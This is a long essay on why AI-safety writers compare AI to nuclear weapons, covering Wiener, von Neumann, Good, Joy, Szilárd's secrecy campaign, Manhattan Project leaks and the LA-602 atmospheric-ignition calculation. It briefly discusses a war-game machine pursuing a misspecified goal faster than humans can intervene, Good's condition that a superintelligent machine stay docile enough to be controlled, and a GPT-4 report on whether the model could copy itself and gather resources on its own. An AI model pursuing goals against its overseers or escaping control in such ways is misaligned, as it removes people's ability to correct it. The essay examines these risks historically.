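# Why people working on AI safety compare AI to nuclear weapons

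## What the comparison is, and where AI researchers first made it

People who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) compare it with nuclear weapons more than with any other technology. They call the effort to build advanced AI a new Manhattan Project, after the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. They propose agencies like the ones that inspect nuclear reactors, and they liken the heads of AI companies to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the laboratory that designed the bombs. By 2026 the comparison had spread far beyond specialists. That year Rebecca Gibbons wrote in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and strategy, that it appeared throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. She judged that it had prevailed over some fifty other comparisons, including electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact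 with extraterrestrials.

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons disagree about what should be done. Some want to move faster. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the current race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons gives both examples. Others use nuclear history to argue for restraint, and *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) collects several cases. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested one like the American regulator of nuclear power plants. Leading machine-learning scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.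 Any explanation of why the comparison caught on has to account for its use by both groups.

### The nuclear background

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can break in two and release energy and two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. In a small lump of material, most of these neutrons escape. Above a certain size, the critical mass, each fission causes on average more than one further fission, and the reaction grows exponentially. This chain reaction takes about a millionth of a second in a bomb. The hard part for a country trying to build a bomb is getting the material, since natural uranium contains less than one per cent uranium-235 and plutonium has to be made in a reactor.

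The Manhattan Project solved that problem during the Second World War, initially out of fear that Germany would solve it first. Its scientists tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August and another on Nagasaki three days later; estimates of the dead by the end of that year range from about 110,000 to more than 200,000. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Both countries then developed the hydrogen bomb, which uses a fission explosion to fuse light nuclei and can release hundreds of times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, or more. By 1955 both had tested hydrogen bombs that an aircraft could carry. From the late 1950s, long-range missiles could travel between the two countries in roughly half an hour, which left less time to check a warning or change a decision.

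### Who makes the comparison

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, inside and outside the companies that build it. Much of the community worries about superintelligence, an AI system that would far exceed the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and about existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects. Many members came through either effective altruism or the rationalist movement. Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to find where money and work do the most good, and they have become large funders of AI safety. The rationalists gathered around the website LessWrong, where much early writing on AI risk appeared.

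These circles overlap heavily, with each other and with the companies. Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism and since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI 30 million dollars in 2017. Muehlhauser's career also shows the overlap. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI risk for LessWrong while running the Singularity Institute, a rationalist research organisation that aimed to make the consequences of an "intelligence explosion" good. He later made grants on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, whose website hosts a copy of the timeline, and for a while he sat on the board of Anthropic, a company that builds advanced AI. These ties mean that an idea can travel quickly from a web forum to a funder to a company's board, though people who fear AI don't all belong to a single circle.

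### The bomb and the thinking machine, 1947 to 2000

The link between nuclear weapons and thinking machines is much older than the AI safety community. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on anti-aircraft fire during part of the Second World War. A gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be, so Wiener worked on a device to predict a pilot's path from his past movements. Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, traces how Wiener came to see this predictor as a model of the enemy pilot, then of the Allied gunner, and finally of the mind in general. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, grew out of this work, so one of the founding sciences of intelligent machinery began as weapons research, though not as research on the bomb.

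Hiroshima changed what Wiener was willing to do with his results. When a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper that might help with guided missiles, he refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his answer. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that to provide scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He wrote that the atomic scientists had ended up putting unlimited power into the hands of the people they least trusted to use it. He conceded that the man could still get the paper from the government, but he protested anyway so that other scientists would have to think about their own position. The letter is about missiles and the duty of scientists and does not discuss thinking machines.

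A year later Wiener made the connection to his own field in *Cybernetics* (1948), a few pages of which appear in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*. He described the fast computer as an ideal central nervous system for automatic control. He wrote that he had recognised its enormous potential for good and evil long before the bombing of Nagasaki, and that he and his colleagues could only hand their science over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima".

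Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, started from checkers programs that could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. He expected someone to use such learning machines to decide when to press the button in a nuclear war. But a learning machine needs a record of past games, and enough experience of nuclear war to train one would probably have wiped out humanity first. The programmers would therefore have to train it on a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival to do it. People couldn't count on stepping in, because the machine would act faster than they could understand what it was doing. Wiener concluded that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. AI researchers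 now call this the alignment problem, and Wiener's gravest example of it was nuclear war.

John von Neumann was much more closely involved with nuclear weapons. He worked on the Manhattan Project, helped design the computer that did calculations for the hydrogen bomb, and advised the armed forces and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In 1955, when *Fortune* magazine published his essay on the future of technology, he was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. The essay was part of a series on the "fabulous future" of America in 1980, and The Free Press has remarked on how poorly it fit the cheerful mood of the other contributions.

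In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), von Neumann argued that technology had become dangerous because it had run out of room to expand. Faster machines and communications had mainly let people do larger things over larger areas in the same time, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. For two centuries, new territory and larger political units had made this tolerable, but by the 1950s there was no room left. He saw nuclear weapons as the climax of this development, not its cause. He wrote that the globe was "dangerously small" for the explosions people would be able to produce by 1980.

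Von Neumann did not think that banning particular inventions would help, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. In the essay's closing passage, which *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces for rationalist readers, he concluded that the only option left was a long series of small, correct decisions. He discussed automation as one development among several, but he did not write out of fear of machines that outthink people. His more famous remark, that accelerating progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history, comes from a friend's recollection of a conversation. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularised the word in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), observed that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

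In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing had already compared most minds to an atomic pile (a nuclear reactor) below critical size. An idea that enters such a mind causes a little activity, which then dies away. He asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical", so that one idea would set off a train of others. I. J. Good later put the idea in the form that lasted. According to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Good had been chief statistician in Turing's code-breaking team during the war. He finished the first draft of his paper in April 1963, thanking a typist "of IDA", most likely the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that serves the Pentagon.

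*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by I. J. Good, defines such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The process resembles a nuclear chain reaction, in which each step produces the means of a further one, though the word "explosion" alone does not prove that Good had that comparison in mind. He thought someone would probably build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

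Good opens his paper with the hopeful claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. James Barrat, in a book extract on Gizmodo, notes that most people who quote Good leave this sentence out. Barrat also reports that in 1998 Good wrote, in a note about his own life, that "survival" should perhaps read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines. The AI safety community usually quotes the earlier Good, but its views sound much closer to what he wrote in 1998.

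Bill Joy was the first of these writers to compare the atomic bomb with intelligent machines at length and ask what followed. He was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a computer maker. Early in his career he had worked for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, putting an operating system on the internet. The military funded that work, but it was hardly weapons work. Of Wiener, von Neumann, Turing, Good and Joy, only von Neumann worked on the bomb itself. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned of three technologies, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, and thought that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. He took a lesson about momentum from the Manhattan Project. Its scientists had set out to forestall Hitler, but they kept working after Germany surrendered, and Joy suspected that this was mainly because the first test was so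 near.

Joy was equally clear about where the parallel fails. A bomb explodes only once, but robots and engineered organisms can copy themselves, and making them might require only knowledge rather than rare materials and large plants. The Manhattan Project was a response to a wartime enemy, whereas Joy thought his own industry was driven by profit, habit and curiosity. Governments could keep weapons work inside national laboratories and detect a test by its radioactivity, but nobody could expect to confine or monitor mass-market products in the same way. Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", a refusal to pursue certain kinds of knowledge, which he modelled on the American decision to give up biological weapons rather than on nuclear history. Von Neumann would have doubted that this could work, for the reason he gave in 1955. The two men had much the same fear but favoured opposite policies,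 and people who worry about AI still disagree in the same way.

### Three explanations

One possible reason this comparison prevailed over the others is that the two situations are alike in ways that matter. There is some truth in this. Klyman and Piliero point out that bombs and advanced AI both depend on finite physical inputs, which are enriched uranium or plutonium for bombs and compute for AI, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI systems. They also think the differences outweigh the similarities, much as Joy's list would suggest. If likeness explains the comparison, we would expect people to use it only where the two cases match, and people with no connection to the Cold War to arrive at it independently. We would also expect reasoning from the bomb to produce accurate predictions about AI.

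The comparison may instead be inherited from people who lived through the Cold War and often worked for it. If so, citations, teachers, shared institutions and borrowed terms should connect them to later AI researchers. These links are clear for Good. Vinge quoted him, the Singularity Institute built its mission around his phrase, and Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, follows the idea of a singularity from von Neumann through Vinge to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. The evidence is much weaker for Wiener. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a LessWrong post, expresses surprise at how strongly the 1960 article overlapped with the site's own discussions. This suggests that LessWrong reached the same worry independently and discovered Wiener's article afterwards, which supports likeness better than inheritance. *Can We Survive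 Technology by John von Neumann*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise presents von Neumann's essay as an early work on global catastrophic risk, a label from a later period. The best evidence for inheritance comes from cases where people keep a Cold War idea even though it fits AI badly.

A third possibility is that people make the comparison because it is useful. The bomb is the one technology that everybody already believes could end civilisation, so comparing AI to it persuades officials and motivates researchers, and may flatter researchers by likening them to Oppenheimer. If so, we would expect speakers to change the parallel to suit the audience, citing the Manhattan Project when they want money and nuclear inspectors when they want rules, and to leave out any history that weakens their case. The habit of quoting Good without his hopeful first sentence is a small example,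 though writers may simply have copied the shortened quotation from earlier books.

A comparison can be apt, inherited and convenient at once, so an episode that fits all three explanations does little to decide between them. Episodes are more useful when people keep an idea after the circumstances that produced it have gone, or drop a parallel as soon as it stops helping them.

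## Leó Szilárd: predicting a dangerous technology and trying to keep it secret

Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He spent the following years trying to keep the idea away from Germany and to interest the British and American governments in it. In the short version of his story, a famous expert dismissed the danger, while an outsider saw it coming and acted. People who warn about AI like this version because they see themselves in a similar position. Most of it did happen, but Szilárd's ideas were more confused, and his actions had less effect, than it suggests.

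### From "moonshine" to a secret patent

Szilárd was teaching physics in Berlin when Hitler came to power in 1933. He kept two packed suitcases in his room and took a train to Vienna around the beginning of April. His train was empty, but the same train was full the next day, and Nazi officials stopped it at the border and interrogated the passengers. In *Reminiscences* (1968), Szilárd concluded that people who want to succeed don't have to be much cleverer than others, only a day earlier. He went on to London, where he helped start a committee that found jobs for refugee scholars, though he had no job himself.

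On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Szilárd read about the speech in a newspaper. He was still thinking about it when he stopped at a traffic light in Southampton Row. As he crossed the street, he realized that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. A year earlier he had read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined a war fought with atomic bombs. He had taken it as fiction, but because of it he knew at once what a chain reaction might lead to.

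In the spring of 1934 Szilárd applied for a patent on the chain reaction. The War Office refused to keep it secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936, after he warned of bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". Szilárd later said that he had wanted to stop the idea from becoming public, and that under British law he could only do so by giving the patent to the government. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks that Szilárd mainly wanted British officials to examine the idea and pay for research on it (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014).

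Other physicists showed little interest, and Wellerstein thinks they had good reason. Szilárd's patent described what would follow if a certain kind of nuclear reaction existed, but in 1934 nobody knew of one. Szilárd first suspected beryllium, because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong and made beryllium look unstable. He then tried and failed to raise £2,000 to have all 92 elements tested. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found that neutrons could split uranium. When Szilárd heard about this in January, he cabled the Admiralty to cancel his letter.

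### The campaign to withhold the results

By then Szilárd was in New York, where Enrico Fermi, a refugee from Fascist Italy, had just arrived at Columbia University. Fermi had also seen that fission might make a chain reaction possible. Szilárd asked him, through their colleague Isidor Rabi, to keep quiet about it, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" When Szilárd and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, meaning about ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

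Szilárd recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilárd took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, describes the same misunderstanding about AI in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). He writes that AI researchers at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico thought it was conservative to assume that progress would not be faster than expected, while people who worked on safety thought it was conservative to assume that progress would be faster.

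A chain reaction could work only if each fission released enough neutrons. In March 1939 Szilárd borrowed 2,000 dollars, rented a gram of radium, and with Walter Zinn saw neutrons coming out of uranium as it split. Fermi's group saw them too. Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and Edward Teller then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed, but he said that this was a democracy and accepted the majority's view. Almost at once they learned that Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had reported in *Nature* that fission released neutrons. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep, but Szilárd pointed out that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission.

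Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), uses letters and cables to reconstruct what Szilárd and his friends did next. They proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile share the manuscripts privately. Prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington supported the plan. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that anyone could keep such a secret but agreed to try. On 31 March the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the proposal to Paris.

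Joliot-Curie's team considered the request seriously but turned it down. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues also feared that someone else would publish first, and that they would lose credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Fermi had written to Joliot-Curie in February without mentioning secrecy, and an American news release had wrongly implied that the Washington group had already announced their discovery. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible.

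Governments reacted within days. The physicist George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, scientists wrote to two ministries, officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April, and the war office then started a project.

Szilárd had more success in 1940. He withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and he persuaded Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to hold back one that described how a reactor could make the element now called plutonium. Fermi's measurements had shown that carbon was a good material for slowing neutrons in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilárd asked him to keep this secret, but he gave in when the head of his department asked as well. That June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium without realising its importance, and other scientists protested. Within a few weeks Gregory Breit, a physicist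 at the University of Wisconsin, had set up a committee, run by physicists without the government, that reviewed every American paper on fission before publication.

### The Einstein letter and the German bomb

In the summer of 1939, Szilárd and his friend Eugene Wigner worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Szilárd remembered that Albert Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so the two men drove to Long Island to ask him to warn Belgium. The plan became a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed. The letter, dated 2 August, warned that Germany might make atomic bombs and urged the United States to support research on chain reactions.

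Hargittai's *Physics World* profile, *Leo Szilard*, gives the popular account that the letter to Roosevelt eventually led to the Manhattan Project, but Wellerstein doubts this. Roosevelt responded by creating the Advisory Committee on Uranium, which only paid for experiments on whether a bomb was feasible. According to Ord, the American programme spent about 15 million dollars in the three years before the autumn of 1942 and about 1.8 billion in the three years after.

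The change came from Britain, where scientists finished a secret study, the MAUD report, in July 1941. It concluded that a bomb was practical. The chairman of the American committee filed his copy away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied and persuaded several influential Americans that the British were right. Wellerstein thinks the bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time even if Szilárd and Einstein had never written.

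The American authorities did not trust Szilárd with the secrets he had worked to protect. An Army intelligence report from August 1940, quoted in The New York Review of Books, called him "very pro-German" and advised against employing him on secret work.

The German nuclear programme went well at first. Its scientists worked out in July 1940 that plutonium could be used in a bomb, and in April 1942 they got a net gain of neutrons from an experimental reactor, three months before the Americans did. Ord points out that Germany could have afforded a bomb, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the Manhattan Project. But about half of the German nuclear physicists who had been cited before 1933 had emigrated. The rest never made the case for a large project, and in 1942 Germany stopped trying to build a bomb. Its scientists kept working on reactors and came close to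 a self-sustaining reaction in early 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail. The Manhattan Project was trying to beat Germany to a bomb that Germany had already stopped trying to build, though nobody on the Allied side could be sure of that at the time.

Szilárd's secrecy may have contributed to the German failure. German scientists measured carbon wrongly and rejected it, so they depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They would have seen their mistake if Fermi's figure had been published, and Weart thinks publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and the Germans do not seem to have noticed it.

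### Szilárd as an argument about AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang tell the story early in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), their proposal for how states should handle advanced AI. They write that Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine in 1933, that Szilárd sketched the chain reaction the next day, and that AI is now "at a similar stage". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, told the same story in *Human Compatible* (2019). He used it to argue that people shouldn't feel safe just because experts think a breakthrough is far off, since a single idea can prove those experts wrong.

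The story shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about his own field, so expert doubt is not proof. But we can't tell from it how often this happens. Suppose experts dismiss a hundred alarming predictions and two come true. People will tell stories about those two for decades and forget the other ninety-eight, so someone who knows only the stories will think that dismissed warnings usually come true. To estimate the chance that a dismissed warning is right, we would have to count the failures too. Wellerstein calls Szilárd "half-crank and half-visionary" and wonders whether a visionary is just a crank who later turns out to be correct. Ord concludes, more modestly, that a prominent expert's confident dismissal is weaker evidence than it seems.

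Some details also complicate the anecdote. Ord notes that Szilárd may have had his idea a few days after the speech and may not have realised at first that the reaction would grow exponentially. Rutherford may have been less dismissive than he sounded, since he privately told a minister that nuclear energy might one day have a decisive effect on war. The parallel with AI has also weakened as the warnings have spread. Hendrycks and his co-authors go on to cite the fears of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are two of the scientists who created modern AI rather than outsiders whom the experts ignore.

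*Examples of early action on risks* (2016) lists past efforts that partly resembled work on AI safety. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for cases where someone acted at least fifteen years early on a new kind of danger that most leading scientists did not worry about. The response also had to have little other use and offer little chance to learn from mistakes. AI Impacts found four partial matches, all concerning the atomic bomb: Szilárd's patent, his campaign for secrecy, the Einstein letter and Wells's novel. It did not claim that the search was complete, and finding so few cases could mean that such efforts usually fail or that people rarely make them. Either way, people looking for a precedent for early work on AI risk have few options besides Szilárd.

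### What Katja Grace found

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, was interested in Szilárd's story because it also tried to act early on a danger that most experts dismissed. In 2015 it published a 72-page study of Szilárd by Katja Grace, who also ran AI Impacts. According to MIRI's *New report*, which summarises the study, people had cited Szilárd as someone who predicted a disruptive technology years ahead and reduced the risk. Grace investigated whether this was true and whether it held any lessons for advanced AI, using primary and secondary sources and two interviews, one with Wellerstein.

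Her first finding supports the popular story. Szilárd was right that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times as powerful as any before it, and that such bombs might matter in the war with Germany. Her other findings concern what he achieved, and they are less flattering:

- It is unclear whether the patent was meant to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, and it did neither.
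- His later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print and encouraged others to do the same, but they largely ended when Joliot-Curie published.
- These efforts probably slowed the German programme on average, though this may have made little difference, because the programme fell far behind for other reasons.
- The Einstein letter did alert Roosevelt, but the committee he created does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

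MIRI cautioned that nobody had independently checked these conclusions. The conclusion about secrecy probably understates what Szilárd achieved. Weart's account shows that physicists withheld the carbon and plutonium results a year after Joliot-Curie published, and Wellerstein considers Szilárd's most important legacy to be the system of review that grew out of his campaign.

Grace's study shows that foreseeing a technology is much easier than steering it, which was unwelcome news for an organisation like MIRI. MIRI asked the question and published the answer, which counts against the idea that people in AI safety use nuclear history only when it helps them. But the study did little to change how others told the story. Ten years later, *Superintelligence Strategy* gave the short version, in which Szilárd's idea "ultimately birthed the nuclear age".

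### Leaks and the timing of safety research

In a 2022 report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation then based in Oxford, Ord found that the Manhattan Project had not kept its secrets for very long. The British finished the MAUD report in July 1941, and by September a Soviet spy in London, John Cairncross, had sent Moscow a summary. American scientists isolated plutonium in early 1941, and Soviet scientists learned from spies in March 1943 that it could be used in a bomb. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied about 10,000 typewritten pages. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years.

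Secrecy also sometimes gave information away. Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project, then removed a sentence about a problem in reactors from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions, noticed the deletion, and realised that the problem was important.

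Ord used this record to criticise a plan to build more powerful AI systems first and work out how to control them shortly before they reached general intelligence. The plan works only if a developer has a long enough lead to stop and do that work. Ord estimated that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed, important ideas would leak within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, leaving almost no time to stop, so safety research has to happen alongside research on AI.

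Ord accepts that the Soviet Union may be a special case, because it had a large spy network before the war and many of its agents were communists who believed they were helping the world. He still expects spying to work well in future, and suggests a belief in open technology could motivate people to leak today.

A bigger difficulty is that countries that knew how to make a bomb still had to build plants to produce the material for it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, despite all that its spies had sent, and Britain took until 1952 even though it had scientists at Los Alamos. Training an AI system, by contrast, produces a file of numbers called weights. A thief who copies the file has the finished system and needs only enough chips to run it. Nuclear history may therefore overstate how long an AI developer could keep its lead, which would strengthen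 Ord's conclusion.

### Whether to publish AI research

People who want to restrict the publication of dangerous AI research can point to April 1939. Nearly everyone Szilárd's group had asked agreed to wait, but one laboratory refused, and governments started nuclear research within weeks. Ord connects this with what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If several people can each release something on their own, the person most optimistic about the consequences decides for everybody, even if all the others think it a mistake. One remedy is for the group to vote and everyone to accept the result, as Fermi did in March. Advocates of restriction can also cite Breit's committee as evidence that scientists can censor themselves without a government forcing them to.

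People who favour open publication can cite the same events. Within about a week of the news of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each independently thought of a chain reaction, so silence from any one of them would not have delayed the idea for long. Secrecy also hurt the side that practised it, since the MAUD report was filed away while American scientists who needed it did not know it existed. Bohr objected to secrecy on principle because he thought science had to be open and stand above national disputes. Even Szilárd and Teller later argued for the advantages of open publication.

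The dispute over secrecy in AI is now largely about model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to prioritize keeping the weights of the most advanced systems away from terrorists and other hostile groups, and they warn that open-weight models, which anyone can download, increase the danger. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration instead encouraged American developers to release open models, partly so that start-ups would not have to depend on a few large companies.

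The events of 1939 are only partly comparable to this dispute. Joliot-Curie published a measurement, and anyone who wanted to use it still faced years of industrial work. A developer who releases a model's weights gives away a working system and cannot take it back, so a mistake could do more harm than his did. But secrecy is also harder to arrange now. Szilárd's group had to persuade only a handful of laboratories, and just two of them, at Columbia and in Paris, were doing the decisive experiment. Many companies in several countries now train advanced AI systems, and any of them can publish over the others' objections.

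## The calculation that the first bomb would not ignite the atmosphere

Szilárd's chain reaction could run only through uranium or plutonium, so it would stop once the bomb blew itself apart. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether the explosion might start a second reaction in the air, which would not stop when the bomb came apart.

Robert Oppenheimer had gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley that July to work out how to build the bomb. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Teller already had a bigger weapon in mind. The year before, Fermi had suggested to him that a fission explosion could ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Light nuclei release energy when they fuse, but they repel each other and only fuse at enormous temperatures, which a fission bomb would briefly produce.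 Teller realised that air is made of light nuclei too. Nearly four fifths of it is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release a lot of energy if they fuse. If one patch of burning air could heat the next enough to ignite it, the fire would spread around the planet. The hydrogen in the oceans raised the same worry.

Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures, and forty years later he said that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". But Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, who was on holiday there. The visit more likely took place in the summer of 1942, while the Berkeley group was meeting, although Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates it to July 1943. They decided to have the danger calculated while work on the bomb continued, because they feared that Germany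 would build one first.

German leaders heard about a similar danger in 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction was certain to stop and did not get a clear answer. Speer recalled that Hitler disliked the idea of the earth turning into a glowing star under his rule, though he sometimes joked about it.

By 1945 the physicists at Los Alamos considered the question settled. Just before the first test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* opens with this bet and adds that it was less reckless than it sounds, because Bethe had already calculated that this was almost certainly impossible.

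### Why the air does not burn

The best-known version of the calculation is LA-602, a report that Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first test. They considered hydrogen bombs as well as the fission bombs that already existed. The American government kept the report classified until 1973.

A fire spreads only if the burning material produces heat faster than it loses it, which is why a wet log won't burn. They applied the same reasoning to the atmosphere by estimating how quickly fusion would heat a patch of very hot air and how quickly the patch would cool, then comparing the two rates at every temperature.

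The heat would come mainly from the fusion of pairs of nitrogen nuclei. Where the three physicists did not know something, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed that fast ones would fuse practically whenever they touched. They also assumed that every fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts, a high figure for this reaction, and that all of this energy would stay where it was produced. Because an explosion over the sea would throw up clouds of steam, they checked whether the hydrogen in the steam could make matters worse, and found that it would not add enough to ignite the atmosphere.

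The cooling comes from electrons. Fast nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and these electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to the X-rays that they carry the energy away. Physicists understood this process much better than nitrogen fusion, so they could trust their estimate of the energy lost more than their estimate of the energy gained.

They found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at any temperature. They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It fell quickly as the air got hotter, to a minimum of only 1.6 at just above 10 million electronvolts. That is more than a hundred billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

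No bomb of the time could come close to this. To give a fire any chance of spreading, a bomb would have to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air to that temperature, which would take the complete fission of over a tonne of uranium or plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb fissioned about a kilogram. A region that large would also lose energy through Compton scattering, in which escaping X-rays collide with hot electrons and carry off some of their energy.

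Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread. But they thought a less simple kind of burning might keep itself going, though this was very unlikely, and that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might produce enough shock and radioactivity to cause a worldwide catastrophe. They recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

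Later writers have quoted LA-602 selectively. Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the summary at length but cuts the sentence about the safety factor, which the physicists themselves called disquieting. By contrast, Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, quotes the closing call for further work. He compares it with OpenAI's technical report on its GPT-4 model, where the company said that the model could probably not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that "further research is needed". He argues that in both cases people went ahead with the doubt unresolved. But he treats LA-602 as if it came before the first test, in July 1945. Nobody wrote down the report's doubts until the following year, so the people who ran the test can't have ignored them.

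Bethe became more certain over time. Shortly after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely" that atomic bombs could ignite the air or the sea. In the 1970s he wrote that ignition was impossible and "not a matter of probabilities". Modern physics supports the later statement, but the earlier one is probably closer to what the physicists could honestly claim in 1945.

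### The three-in-a-million threshold

AI researchers often tell a version of this story in which Compton supposedly decided that the project could continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower.

The number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, after interviewing Compton. There are good reasons to doubt it. Bethe thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley repeated her story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975, Bethe wrote to the magazine to call the claim nonsense. *Nautilus* also notes that many of Compton's quotations in the article match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so parts of the interview may not have taken place.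 In the memoir, Compton gave no odds and recalled a stricter condition, that the bomb must never be made unless the calculations firmly ruled out an explosion of the air or sea.

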